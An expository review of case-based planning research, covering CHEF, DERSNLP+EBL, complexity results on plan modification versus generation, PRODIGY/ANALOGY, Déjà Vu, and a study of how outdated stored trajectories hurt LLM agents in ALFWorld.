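When CHEF predicts a problem but has no suitable recipe that avoids it, it can reuse an earlier repair without the recipe it came from. After its duck dumplings came out greasy, CHEF added a step to remove the fat and stored that step under "duck." When later asked for duck with pasta, it predicted the same problem, but no pasta recipe in memory dealt with duck fat. It therefore adapted a pork pasta recipe and added the fat-removal step before running it. CHEF can do this only with simple repairs. A repair that depends on the particular steps of one recipe, like the split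 stir-fry, doesn't transfer reliably to others.

In *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures*, Hammond calls this approach "anticipate and avoid" and contrasts it with the older "create and debug" approach, in which a planner made a separate plan for each goal, combined the plans and then fixed the conflicts. Even if the planner fixed a conflict well, it could not find that fix again when the same conflict arose between different goals.

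### A fallen soufflé

Unlike the beef with broccoli, which failed after a substitution, CHEF's strawberry soufflé failed after an addition. CHEF started from a vanilla soufflé and added two steps, pulping a cup of strawberries and mixing them into the batter. The soufflé fell because the fruit added 2.4 teaspoons of liquid, which upset the balance between liquid and whipped egg that makes the batter rise.

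CHEF's strategies produced four possible repairs: use strawberry preserves, drain the fruit, mix in more flour, or add egg white. It chose the egg white because that changed the recipe least and seemed least likely to cause a new problem. The warning it stored covers any fruit or liquid flavoring in a soufflé. A request for a soufflé with kirsch, a cherry liqueur, therefore led CHEF to the strawberry recipe, although kirsch isn't a fruit and needs no pulping. Raspberries could also replace the strawberries, because they release liquid too and still require the extra egg white.

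Learning from one failure thus helped CHEF avoid several others. But a repaired recipe also becomes a precedent, and its repair may be wrong for the next dish. When the strawberry soufflé was the only soufflé in memory, CHEF based a chocolate soufflé on it and kept the extra egg white. The chocolate soufflé had no fruit juice for the egg white to balance, so it came out dry.

The seafood recipes went wrong in a similar way. Stir-fried fish tasted of iodine, so CHEF began marinating it in rice wine. When it reused the marinade in a shrimp dish, the shrimp became too slippery to shell, so it had to shell the shrimp before marinating them. For fish with peanuts, CHEF added salt to bring out the nuts' flavor. The salt brought back the iodine taste, and adding more rice wine to remove it made the fish soggy, so CHEF replaced some of the wine with crushed ginger. Each repair solved the problem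 that prompted it but depended on conditions that the next request changed.

CHEF started with ten recipes and created 21 more, and Hammond describes initial failures in eight of the new ones. Hammond chose requests that would cause problems or test what CHEF had learned, so these results don't show how often precedents mislead. The examples show how the method works, but Hammond did not compare CHEF's performance with another planner's.

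### A second parcel off the route

Ihrig and Kambhampati did make such a comparison for their planner, DERSNLP+EBL. Unlike CHEF, it loses only search time when it reuses a bad precedent. "EBL" stands for *explanation-based learning*, which means working out why one example turned out as it did and keeping only the facts that mattered.

Suppose the planner has stored the delivery from the start of this report, in which a plane at airport A collects a parcel at B and takes it to C. A new order adds a second parcel, also bound for C. If this parcel is at A or B, the planner can keep the old flights and add steps to load and unload it. If it is at D, a good route would be A to B to D to C, but the planner can't use that route if it keeps the precedent's direct flight from B to C.

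The plane could still deliver the first parcel and go back for the second if it were allowed to visit the same airport twice. In the experiment based on this example, Ihrig and Kambhampati changed the flight action to prevent this, so the planner must give up part of the precedent.

DERSNLP+EBL handles the new order in up to three phases:

1. *Replay.* It repeats every stored decision that still applies and makes no new ones. The result is a *skeletal plan* that contains only what the precedent recommended, here the flights from A to B and B to C and the handling of the first parcel.
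2. *Extension.* It tries to complete the skeletal plan, in this case by finding a way to deliver the second parcel without removing anything. A limit on the number of steps keeps this search from going on forever.
3. *Recovery.* If every extension fails, it goes back over the replayed decisions and tries the alternatives.

Some other planners mix replaying old decisions with planning for the extra goals. PRODIGY/ANALOGY, for example, alternates between the two. DERSNLP+EBL keeps them separate, so it can establish that the precedent was at fault. Its skeletal plan contains only the precedent's advice, so if every way of completing that plan fails, no solution within the step limit can include all of that advice.

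Ihrig and Kambhampati state this condition formally. Write R for the replayed decisions, and P and Q for any other sequences of decisions. The precedent is usable on the new problem if there are some P and Q for which

P • R • Q

produces a correct plan, where • means that one sequence follows another. The condition concerns the particular decisions in the precedent. Two goals may be perfectly compatible, and one stored plan for the first goal may extend easily to the second, while another stored plan for the same goal doesn't.

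### Carrying the failure back to the problem

A planner needs more than the fact that a precedent failed to predict when it will fail again. DERSNLP+EBL makes this prediction from the dead ends it reached while extending the precedent. Each dead end is a contradiction between parts of the unfinished plan. For instance, the plan may require one step to come both before and after another, or rely on a starting condition that is false.

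Take the simplest dead end in the parcel example. The planner tries to meet the goal "second parcel at C" by assuming that the parcel is there already. This gives a contradiction:

- the plan relies on the second parcel being at C at the start;
- the second parcel isn't at C at the start.

The planner now asks what must have been true before its last decision for that decision to end in this contradiction. The second fact was true all along. The first arose because the planner was trying to meet an open goal, so it turns back into that goal:

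- "second parcel at C" is a goal that the plan hasn't yet met;
- the second parcel isn't at C at the start.

The planner repeats this for each earlier decision until it reaches the original problem. If d₁ to d_f are the decisions in order and e is the contradiction at the end, the explanation at the beginning is

d₁⁻¹(d₂⁻¹(… d_f⁻¹(e) …))

where d⁻¹ stands for working back through decision d. Doing this for every dead end and combining the results gives the reason that the precedent failed. In the parcel example, there is an extra parcel for the same destination, and it is not at the destination, in the plane or on the plane's route.

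The reason for the failure includes only goals and starting conditions, so a planner can check it against a new problem before searching. It also excludes anything irrelevant to the failure, such as a third parcel that caused no conflict.

A planner couldn't learn as much from the finished plan, which serves both parcels but doesn't show whether the planner extended the precedent or undid parts of it. Ihrig and Kambhampati criticize earlier systems for using only the final plan's structure to decide which goals to store together, because this ignores the retrieval failures along the way.

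### Censors and repairing cases

When recovery succeeds, the planner has a set of decisions that delivers both parcels. It removes those unrelated to the conflict and stores the rest as a *repairing case* directly beneath the precedent that failed. The reason for the failure becomes a *censor* on the old precedent. The next time the planner selects that precedent during a search, it checks whether the reason holds in the new problem and, if so, uses the repairing case instead. If the second parcel is on the route, the censor doesn't apply and the planner can still use the old precedent.

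The same method can also handle changed conditions when no goal has been added. A planner that only partly matches starting conditions may retrieve the original delivery for a parcel that somebody has moved off the route. The explanation is then the mismatched condition rather than a conflicting goal.

Censors also help when a problem needs more than one precedent. Suppose there are three parcels for C, and the second conflicts with each of the others. The planner looks for a precedent for parcel one, but the censor directs it to the repairing case, which covers parcels one and two. The planner then looks for a precedent for parcel three. The single-parcel precedent would fail again because of parcel two, so the censor directs the planner to a second copy of the repairing case. When the planner merges the copies, it skips a stored step if a step already in the plan might do the same job.

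DERSNLP+EBL stores a case with several goals only when those goals have conflicted, which keeps the case base small. One test domain has n ordinary goals and one special goal that conflicts with some ways of achieving them. The planner needs at most 2n + 1 cases, because it stores each ordinary goal once alone and once with the special goal. With 15 ordinary goals, that is at most 31 cases, compared with 560 possible combinations of three goals.

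Testing censors takes little time because it happens only during retrieval. Ihrig and Kambhampati compared their planner, DERSNLP+EBL, with UCPOP+EBL, which learns from failures in much the same way but turns its explanations into rules that it checks at every choice in the search. On block-stacking problems, DERSNLP+EBL was faster after ten training problems. UCPOP+EBL didn't improve significantly, because checking the growing set of rules used up the time the rules saved.

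### Two domains with built-in conflicts

The first experiment tested whether learning from failed retrievals helps when conflicts are common. It used two domains.

In the artificial domain, the planner can achieve each ordinary goal with either of two actions, α or β. A special goal has its own action, which undoes every ordinary goal already achieved and removes a condition that all the β actions need. The planner must therefore do the special action first and then use only α actions. Every test problem included the special goal, so a precedent that used β couldn't form part of any solution, even though it had worked on the original problem.

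The other domain was parcel delivery. Eight parcels and one plane were spread over four cities, and there was a single destination airport. This domain used the altered flight action, so replay failed whenever an extra parcel was off the old route.

The planner trained on 30 problems of one size, then was tested on problems with one more goal. It solved each test problem in three ways: from scratch, with ordinary retrieval, and with retrieval that also used the reasons for failure. Ordinary retrieval matched precedents on the goals they covered and the starting conditions relevant to those goals, a measure that had worked reasonably well in earlier studies.

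The table gives the total search for 30 problems of each size. A *node* is one partial plan the planner examined. The times include retrieval.

| Domain and number of goals | From scratch | Ordinary retrieval | Failure-based retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 | 300 nodes, 2 s | 240 nodes, 4 s | 90 nodes, 1 s |
| Artificial, 3 | 990 nodes, 8 s | 810 nodes, 15 s | 120 nodes, 2 s |
| Artificial, 4 | 2,533 nodes, 21 s | 2,340 nodes, 41 s | 150 nodes, 3 s |
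| Delivery, 2 | 2,735 nodes, 56 s | 1,773 nodes, 34 s | 1,773 nodes, 30 s |
| Delivery, 3 | 20,677 nodes, 402 s | 13,842 nodes, 290 s | 6,924 nodes, 146 s |
| Delivery, 4 | 127,237 nodes, 2,967 s | 38,456 nodes, 916 s | 290 nodes, 32 s |

All three methods solved every problem, and in the delivery domain their plans had the same average length. The methods differed only in how much work they needed to find those plans.

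In the artificial domain, ordinary retrieval made planning slower. With four goals, the planner visited slightly fewer nodes than when planning from scratch but took about twice as long (41 seconds versus 21). None of the replays led to a solution without backtracking over the precedent, whereas all of them did when retrieval used the failure reasons.

The delivery results are more favorable to ordinary reuse. On the four-goal problems, even without failure reasons, the planner visited fewer than a third as many nodes as it did when planning from scratch, and 70% of its replays extended to a solution. With failure reasons, 100% of replays did, and the planner visited fewer than ten nodes per problem on average. On the two-goal problems, failure reasons saved no search, and nearly half the replays still failed.

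These comparisons exaggerate how much a planner would benefit on ordinary work. Ihrig and Kambhampati included a test problem only if the precedent retrieved for it had failed before. They did this to see whether failure reasons help where ordinary retrieval is weak, and they acknowledge that it made failures more likely. The altered flight action and the compulsory special goal also made conflicts more common. The totals leave out each precedent's first failure, even though the planner had to go through it to learn the reason.

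### Random delivery problems

For a fuller evaluation, Ihrig and Kambhampati generated delivery problems at random instead of selecting them. The problems had six cities, six planes and six trucks, and used the normal flight action. Although they didn't arrange for goals to conflict, conflicts were common because a limit on plan length often made it impossible to join separate plans for each goal end to end. For each problem size, they emptied the case base, trained the planner on up to 120 problems and tested it at intervals on the same 30 problems. The planner had 500 seconds for each problem.

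| Goals | Solved from scratch | Solved after 20 training problems | Solved after 120 | Total time from scratch | Total time after 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15 s | 3 s |
| 2 | 90% | 93% | 100% | 1,548 s | 11 s |
| 3 | 53% | 87% | 100% | 7,038 s | 134 s |
| 4 | 43% | 100% | 100% | 8,525 s | 22 s |
| 5 | 0% | 70% | 100% | 15,000 s | 375 s |
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 93% | 15,000 s | 1,244 s |

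The 15,000 seconds come from 30 problems that all ran out of time, so the true saving on the largest problems may be greater. Retrieval took only a few seconds in total. A further test applied the case base from the six-city problems to problems with 15 cities and up to ten goals. The planner solved none of these from scratch within the time limit and did substantially better with replay.

This is good evidence that a planner with a complete model can gain a great deal from precedents, including on problems larger than any it has seen. It is weaker evidence for censors and repairing cases, because Ihrig and Kambhampati compared the full system only with planning from scratch, and not with ordinary retrieval of the same precedents. Some of the improvement must come from reuse itself, and the experiment can't show how much the failure reasons added.

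### What an explanation depends on

Both programs could explain their failures because they had causal rules that covered them. CHEF explains a failed dish with the same rules its simulator used to produce it, so it always finds an explanation. A real soufflé might fall because of a draft from the oven door, and if no rule mentioned drafts, CHEF couldn't trace the failure to its cause. *Issues in the Justification-Based Diagnosis of Planning Failures* makes the general point that a planner can't diagnose a failure until it can identify the assumptions behind its plan and the part each played.

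DERSNLP+EBL assumes that its action descriptions are complete. If the description of unloading left out the customs hold at airport C, the planner could extend the old precedent without reaching a contradiction. With no failed search to explain, it would create no censor and would keep retrieving the same plan.

DERSNLP+EBL's censor can also reject a precedent that would have worked. When the planner constructs the reason for a failure, it ignores attempts to extend the plan that ended because they reached the step limit, even though a longer plan might have succeeded. Ihrig and Kambhampati acknowledge this and report that it caused no practical trouble in their tests, where the main risk was storing duplicate cases.

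Both methods also learn about a conflict only after encountering it or another with the same cause. The first failure adds computing time for DERSNLP+EBL and spoils a simulated dinner for CHEF, but a planner acting in the world might lose the parcel. Hammond notes in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* that the repair method can also work on a plan found to be faulty before it is run, but this requires a model accurate enough to predict the fault. Without one, the planner has to learn about the conflict by acting, and even a good explanation can prevent only later failures.

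## Why adapting an old plan can be harder than making a new one

CHEF made only small changes to a recipe because its designer hoped that a lightly edited plan would still work. Other designers assumed that keeping more of an old plan would leave a planner with less work. Nebel and Koehler (1995) examined this assumption with proofs and experiments in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, and found that trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can turn an easy planning problem into a hard one.

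### Planning with a quota

Nebel and Koehler compare two yes-or-no questions. The plan-existence problem, PLANSAT, is whether any sequence of the available actions leads from the initial state to the goal. The modification problem, MODSAT, also includes an old plan, which solved another problem with the same actions, and a number k. The question is then whether some plan solves the new problem and contains at least k steps of the old one.

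A new plan can "contain" old steps in several senses. In the strictest, the planner may delete steps from the old plan and add new ones only before or after the steps that remain. A looser definition also allows insertions in the middle, as long as the remaining steps keep their order. Under the loosest, order doesn't matter, only the number of old steps that reappear.

A planner is *conservative* if it tries to make k, the number of old steps it keeps, as large as possible. This makes sense when a plan is already under way and dropping a step has consequences, for example because somebody has booked the plane. When a planner takes a plan from its case base, the only reason to keep the old steps is to save computation.

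To judge whether it does, Nebel and Koehler use complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A program solves a problem of size n in *polynomial time* if the time stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. *PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either kind. PLANSAT is PSPACE-complete in its general form.

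MODSAT can't be easier than PLANSAT, because the two are the same problem when the old plan is empty and k = 0. In general it isn't harder either, since both are PSPACE-complete. But it can be harder when planning from scratch is easy. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems that a program can solve from scratch in polynomial time, but for which meeting the quota is NP-complete in both versions that preserve order. This holds even if the old and new problems have the same initial state and their goals differ by a single fact.

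### One extra goal, ten old steps

An everyday example illustrates the construction in their proof. A building has three rooms, each with a front door and a back door, and four alarm zones. A robot caretaker has to leave every door locked and every alarm on. Its stored ten-step plan is to lock the six doors and then switch on the four zones. The robot can't unlock a door it has locked, and it can't switch on a zone that is already on.

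The new problem adds one goal, a safety certificate. Before the robot can issue it, an inspector must enter every room and run a list of tests with all four alarms on. The inspector can enter a room through either door, but each test requires at least one of a few particular doors to be open. For example, one test requires the front door of room 1 or the back door of room 2 to be open.

Planning from scratch is easy. The robot switches on the alarms, lets the inspector finish while every door is open, issues the certificate and then locks the doors. But the extra goal reverses the order of the old plan, so at most six of its ten steps can stay in their original sequence.

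Now suppose the planner has to keep seven steps. It can drop only three, so it can't move all four alarm steps to the front. At least one alarm therefore goes on at the end of the old plan, and the inspection must come after that, when the old plan has already locked every door. The planner has to drop one locking step for each room and lock those doors after the inspector leaves, which uses up all three deletions.

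The planner must also work out which of the two doors to leave open in each room so that every test is possible. Three rooms give 2³ = 8 combinations, and perhaps only one of them works. Thirty rooms give more than a billion. This is equivalent to the *satisfiability problem*, a standard NP-complete problem in which each variable in a formula must be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Here each room is a variable and each test is a clause.

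A planner starting from scratch never faces this choice, because it can leave both doors open until the inspector has finished. The quota makes modification hard by ruling out this easy plan. If order didn't count, the easy plan would meet the quota, since it contains all ten old steps. Under that looser definition, Nebel and Koehler could not find a case where planning is easy but modification is NP-complete.

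### Reuse without a quota

Dropping the quota removes this extra difficulty but doesn't guarantee that adapting a plan is faster than making a new one. Suppose a program could always adapt a plan quickly when the goal grew by one fact, and could keep any amount of the old plan. It could start with an empty plan for an empty goal, then add the facts one at a time and adapt the plan after each. After as many rounds as there are facts in the goal, it would have solved the whole problem from scratch. So where planning is hard in the worst case, adapting a plan to one extra fact must be hard too. For this comparison, Nebel and Koehler measure difficulty against the size of the problem and ignore the length of the old plan.

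They also proved that finding the largest reusable part of a plan is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This makes it hard to mark the steps worth keeping in a quick first pass and then plan the rest as usual. Whether a set of steps is worth keeping depends on whether the planner can complete a plan around them, and finding that out is itself a planning problem.

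### Matching old objects to new ones

A planner also has to decide which objects in the new problem correspond to those in the old one. In the parcel example this meant replacing airport B with D, but it can take much more work when many objects are similar. Nebel and Koehler define the best match as the assignment of old objects to new ones that gives the two problems the most goals in common, using shared starting facts to break ties. Finding this match is NP-hard, even if the initial states are empty. Eight interchangeable blocks allow 8! = 40,320 assignments, and the planner may have to repeat the search for many stored plans.

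In the *blocks world*, a standard test domain, a planner stacks blocks into towers. If the goal is a single tower, the order of its blocks leaves few sensible matches, and a program can find the best one in polynomial time. Finding the best match is NP-hard when the goal is a set of towers, yet a program can plan for several towers from scratch in polynomial time if the plan needn't be the shortest. A planner that always looks for the best match could therefore take longer to choose a precedent than to plan without one.

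### Timing SPA and MRL

Nebel and Koehler then timed two planners, SPA and MRL. Hanks and Weld describe SPA as using the old plan as the starting point for a search through partial plans. MRL is part of a system that constructs plans as logical proofs. It tries to prove that the old plan solves the new problem, and if the proof fails, it uses the point of failure to determine what to change.

In the main SPA tests, the planner had to build a tower of eight blocks by reusing a plan for another tower, usually a smaller one. Each result was an average over 20 runs.

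| Starting positions | Reuse compared with planning from scratch |
|---|---|
| All blocks on the table in both problems | Never slower |
| Some blocks already stacked in the new problem only | Sometimes slower |
| Some blocks already stacked in both problems | Slower more often; modification sometimes took over five times as long |

Matching time grew exponentially with the number of blocks, partly because Nebel and Koehler chose SPA's general matching method over a faster one designed for single towers. They also left out search guidance written for the blocks world, with which SPA performs much better. The results are a good reason to be cautious about general-purpose reuse, but SPA could perform better than this in a domain its designers had prepared it for.

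MRL's results show that matching time can determine whether reuse is faster than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler tested MRL in the blocks world and on a set of Unix email commands. Planning from scratch and modification each took about the same time in both domains. But MRL had far fewer matches to consider in the email domain, because a message can't match a mailbox, whereas blocks are all of one type. Reuse saved time in the email domain but always lost time in the blocks world.

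Nebel and Koehler considered their test cases too narrow to support more than qualitative conclusions. Still, their experiments show a trade-off for any planner with a case base. Searching thoroughly for the best precedent slows retrieval but makes adaptation easier, while a rough search is fast but may return a plan that takes a long time to repair.

### Why working planners escape the harshest result

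Nebel and Koehler's theorem that modifying a plan can be harder than making a new one applies only to conservative reuse, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible. They pointed out that no existing system worked this way. Existing planners used an old plan as a source of suggestions and kept whatever helped. Even PRIAR, whose designers described it as changing plans minimally, took only polynomial time to choose which part to keep, so it could not have been finding the largest reusable part. Others still cited the theorem as proof that adaptation in general is harder than planning.

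In *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy*, Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau responded to that interpretation for planners that replay earlier decisions. In their example, one truck and a parcel start at A, a second truck and another parcel start at D, and both parcels must go to C. In the stored solution, the trucks meet at B, where the first truck picks up the second parcel and then takes both to C.

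Now the second truck is unavailable. Replay loads the first parcel and drives the first truck to B, then stops, because the next decision needs a parcel that isn't there. The planner works out the rest from scratch or turns to another case. A conservative planner would instead send the truck to D for the second parcel and back to B, just to continue the old plan.

Au and colleagues also estimated how much search replay can save. Let b be the average number of ways to extend a partial plan and d the number of decisions on the path to a solution. From-scratch search then grows as bᵈ. If the planner replays l_c decisions and later withdraws l_b of them, the search grows as

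b^(d − (l_c − l_b))

If a planner has b = 3 options at each of d = 12 decisions, planning from scratch could involve about 3¹² = 531,441 partial plans. Replaying eight decisions from an old plan and withdrawing two of them would leave six to make, which reduces the number to 3⁶ = 729. If the planner has to withdraw all eight, the exponent returns to 12, and the worst case is the same as for planning from scratch.

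From this, Au and colleagues conclude that replay can never make planning harder. Their conclusion holds for the size of the search space, but their formula leaves out the time needed to find a precedent and check its decisions. A planner can search less and still take longer, as happened in DERSNLP+EBL's runs in the artificial domain.

### The old plan as a hint

In *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning*, Liberatore removed the quota and treated the old plan as a hint. The planner can ignore the hint, so having it can't make the problem harder, but Liberatore proved that it may not make the problem easier. Deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete even when the planner has a solution to a problem that differs by only one fact in the initial state.

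The proof takes any difficult planning problem and adds a special action that achieves the whole goal at once but requires a certain fact to be true. In the delivery world, this action could be delivering every parcel in a single helicopter trip, which requires a helicopter. The old problem includes a helicopter, so its solution is one step long. The new problem is identical except that the helicopter is missing and no action can produce one. The old plan is therefore useless, and the planner still has to solve the original difficult problem.

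Storing a different plan would not always avoid this difficulty. In Liberatore's first construction, the old problem could also have had a solution that used trucks, which might have been a better precedent. In the second construction, the other actions are impossible while the helicopter is present, so the one-step plan is the only solution to the old problem.

Liberatore's positive result concerns cases that contain more than a plan. For any old problem, a record of polynomial size exists that would let a program decide quickly whether a solution exists for every new problem that differs in only a fixed number of starting facts or goals. The record can be this small because there aren't many such problems. With 100 facts and at most two changes, there are on the order of 100², or 10,000, variants, so the record could list the answer for each. This lends some support to storing extra information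 with a plan, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the record takes to compile. It also doesn't show that derivational traces, or any other records that planners actually keep, are both this small and this useful for deciding quickly.

The benefit disappears once the number of differences can grow with the problem. Liberatore proved that no record or library of polynomial size can then make the question easy in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

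### When few changes are enough

A worst-case proof has to cover precedents that don't help, but people build case-based planners because they expect similar problems to have similar solutions. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013) therefore asked which kinds of similarity are enough to make reuse easy. In their basic problem, the planner keeps the whole old plan but may add steps before it to reach the old starting state and steps after it to reach the new goal.

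They call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* if a program can solve it in time proportional to

f(k) · nᶜ

where n is the size of the problem, c is a constant and k measures something expected to be small. The function f may grow very fast, but as long as k is small, the time grows only polynomially with n. The following table gives their results for different choices of k. The negative answers rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory.

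| What is small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| The number of added steps | No |
| The number of different actions available for those steps | Yes |
| The number of variables those actions mention, such as a truck's location | No |
| The number of values those actions mention, such as particular places | No |
| Both variables and values | Yes |

The first row shows that reusing a plan can be hard even when only a few steps are missing, contrary to a common belief. If 1,000 actions are available, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five steps. If there are only a few distinct actions, the planner can reach a limited number of states, however often it repeats those actions, and can check them all. Real domains often have very many actions, because loading parcel 1 at airport A and loading parcel 2 at airport B count as separate actions. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a case-based planner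 needs a good way to predict which actions a repair will require. They suggest that repairing a plan after a failure during execution may be easier if limited resources leave few actions to choose from.

Adapting a plan gets harder when the planner has more freedom. If it can insert steps anywhere and needn't return to the old starting state, the problem is intractable even when all the quantities in the table are small. The proof allows only one kind of action to be inserted, but the planner still has to decide where to put each copy, and a long plan has many possible places.

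These theorems concern the time a procedure needs if it must solve every possible problem correctly, including problems designed to be difficult. They don't predict how often a language model will make mistakes when it adapts an old plan, because a language model isn't guaranteed to be correct. It may answer quickly and be wrong, or do well because the problems it is given are easy. Its error rate depends on the model and the tasks, and can only be measured by testing.

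### A thousand delivery problems

Case-based planners have greatly reduced planning effort in tests. In *Planning for Complex Tasks*, Veloso tested PRODIGY/ANALOGY on 1,000 delivery problems with up to 20 goals and more than 100 starting facts. The planner learns from simple problems first, then combines several of their solutions to solve harder ones. It stores each case under the goals that interacted and the starting facts that mattered to the solution, so it can ignore many irrelevant differences when retrieving cases.

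If an action isn't possible during replay, the planner suspends the case, plans a way to make the action possible, and then tries to resume. This replay is more persistent than the one in the two-truck example, but it still doesn't require the planner to reuse a minimum number of old steps. The planner abandons a case once it has achieved that case's goals, however few of the old steps it used.

With a limit of 350 seconds per problem, PRODIGY/ANALOGY solved all 1,000 problems, while the same planner without precedents solved 458. On those 458, the planner was 3.6 times as fast overall with reuse, and about 38 times as fast at best. Over the full set, the total time was 39,479 seconds with reuse and 210,986 without, a factor of 5.3.

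That last figure depends heavily on the time limit. The planner without precedents failed on 542 problems, which at 350 seconds each account for about 90% of its total running time. With a higher limit, the factor could have been larger or smaller. The comparison of running times also leaves out retrieval, which Veloso analyzed separately in a doctoral thesis, so it can't resolve Nebel and Koehler's concern about the time spent finding a good precedent.

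Reuse generally didn't make the plans longer, though Veloso had feared it might because the planner interleaved its precedents at random. On the 458 problems that both versions solved, the plans with reuse were shorter in 211 cases, equally long in 168 and longer in 79. The longer ones had between one and six extra steps. Following the precedents one after another would have saved a decision at each step, but the planner might then have wasted a long search before finding a conflict between their goals.

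The theory and the experiments are compatible. Veloso's planner needed good precedents for only one family of problems, while the theorems cover every possible problem, including those for which the precedent is worthless. Nebel and Koehler accepted that reuse could often save time and wanted to find conditions that would guarantee it. Manufacturing was one plausible example, because people who plan how to make a product often start from the plan for a similar design, and similar designs tend to need similar plans.

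### Choosing the case that is easiest to adapt

If the effort of adapting a case determines whether reusing it is worthwhile, a planner could estimate that effort before choosing a case. Smyth and Keane tested this approach, called adaptation-guided retrieval, in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*. They used Déjà Vu, a program that writes control software for vehicles that carry steel coils around a mill.

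Déjà Vu has two kinds of knowledge about adaptation, *specialists* and *strategies*. Each specialist makes one local change. For example, one converts a program for a one-speed vehicle into a program for a two-speed vehicle by adding commands to travel fast and to slow down at the right distance. Each specialist includes a description of its change, which Déjà Vu can read during retrieval without making the change. The ten strategies deal with side effects. Traveling faster uses more power, so the vehicle might stop before it arrives, and one strategy is for detecting this kind of problem and suggesting an extra step to prevent it.

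Retrieval has three stages:

1. The program discards every case that has no specialist in common with the new problem.
2. It pairs the features of each remaining case with those of the new problem, but only where a specialist can make the required change. It rejects any case that leaves part of the new problem uncovered, and estimates the work that the specialists would have to do on the others.
3. It checks which strategies the changes would call for, estimates the extra work, and ranks the cases by both estimates.

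Suppose the new task is to carry a coil at two speeds from one machine to a loading bay, and the memory contains a program for moving an empty vehicle at one speed between two other places. Specialists can change the places, the speed and the load. During retrieval, Déjà Vu also detects that the higher speed may exhaust the power supply and that the height of the carrying platform must suit the coil's diameter. It counts fixing both problems as part of the work and passes the list of changes to the adaptation stage.

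Smyth and Keane compared adaptation-guided retrieval with retrieval by similarity, which scored features by how close together they were in a hierarchy of concepts. Adaptation-guided retrieval selected the easiest case to adapt every time. Similarity-based retrieval did so for 70% of 45 new problems when the library held 45 cases from one mill, but for only 12% when it held 120 cases from eight mills. It scored cases from the same mill as the new problem higher because they involved the same vehicles and places, although a case from another mill was often easier to adapt.

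The 100% is unsurprising, since the method is designed to find exactly the case that the test counted as correct. Smyth and Keane acknowledge that a similarity measure with carefully chosen weights would probably have done better than the one in the test. Solution times are more informative. With 100 cases and the same adaptation knowledge in both versions, Déjà Vu took an average of 2.07 seconds per problem with adaptation-guided retrieval and 6.22 seconds with similarity-based retrieval. These times include both retrieval and adaptation, so the extra analysis during retrieval saved more time than it took.

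Its retrieval time increased with the number of adaptable cases, usually a tenth of the memory or less, and not with the total number of cases. When Smyth and Keane held the number of adaptable cases at three, retrieval time rose much less as the memory grew from 30 cases to 120. They could keep retrieval time constant by stopping at the first adaptable case, though that case might take longer to adapt.

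Adaptation depends on knowledge that somebody has to supply. Without a specialist for speed, Déjà Vu could use only cases that already had the right speed, even if a programmer could easily have changed the others. Some later programs can cover larger differences by chaining several adaptations together. In *Learning to Improve Efficiency for Adaptation Paths*, Leake and Ye discuss one called ROAD, which uses similarity to guide the search for a chain and restarts when similarity proves a poor guide to adaptability.

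An outdated specialist causes the same problem as an outdated action description. Déjà Vu will rate a case as easy to adapt even if the usual changes no longer work.

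## Outdated details and overgeneral rules in stored experience

Both a record and the knowledge a planner uses to adapt it can go out of date. How much this harms the plan depends partly on how detailed the record is.

Suppose an agent once delivered a parcel to airport C. The trajectory contains every command the agent typed, including one that names gate 4. The insight drawn from the same run is only that an agent should collect a parcel before flying to its destination. If gate 4 has since closed, an agent that copies the trajectory will type a command that no longer works, while the insight is still good advice. But perhaps airport C accepted the parcel only because it weighed less than 20 kilograms. The insight leaves out the parcel's weight, which the trajectory includes.

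*Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places memories, skills and rules on a single axis of increasing compression. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) describes a fault at each end: raw records carry over brittle surface details, and summaries of single runs miss what separated success from failure.

### Nineteen outdated lines

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) measured the harm from outdated detail on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The memory held 252 trajectories, all from successful runs. The study fixed the retrieved trajectories in advance, so every version of the agent used the same ten for a given task.

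An agent using the language model Qwen2.5-14B solved 72.4% of the tasks without retrieved memory, but only 20.1% with the full trajectories in its prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.3% to 69.4%.

The trajectories used an older action format than the one the agent now had to use. Suppose the old format was "put apple in fridge" and the new one is "move apple to fridge." A simulator that accepts only the new wording will reject the old one. Li and colleagues used a fixed table to replace old actions that exactly matched its entries, which changed 19 of 877 lines. With the corrected trajectories, the 14B agent solved 82.1% of the tasks.

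Better retrieval would not have fixed this. The trajectories were relevant and had all succeeded, but most of the memory contained a few commands that were standard when it was recorded and had since become outdated.

### Separating length from validity

Full trajectories are also long, at about 15,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, and a small model may perform poorly with that much text. If summaries work better than trajectories, it could be because they are shorter or because they omit the invalid commands. Li and colleagues therefore varied length and action format separately.

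| Memory in the prompt | Average tokens | Success, 14B | Success, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full trajectories, old format | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Shortened trajectories, old format | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full trajectories, current format | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Shortened trajectories, current format | about 1,500 | 70.9% | 83.6% |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |
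| Action sequence only | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |

For the smaller model, cutting the old records to about an eighth of their length recovered only 3 points, while correcting the commands in the full-length records recovered 62. Length mattered more for the larger model, where shortening recovered 11.2 points and correcting the commands recovered 18.7.

MATE, the researchers' complete method, removes the old run's instructions and divides each trajectory into records of the situation before an action, the action, and its effect. It then corrects the outdated actions and packs the result into a limited space. Without the corrections, MATE's success rate with the smaller model fell from 81.3% to 51.5%.

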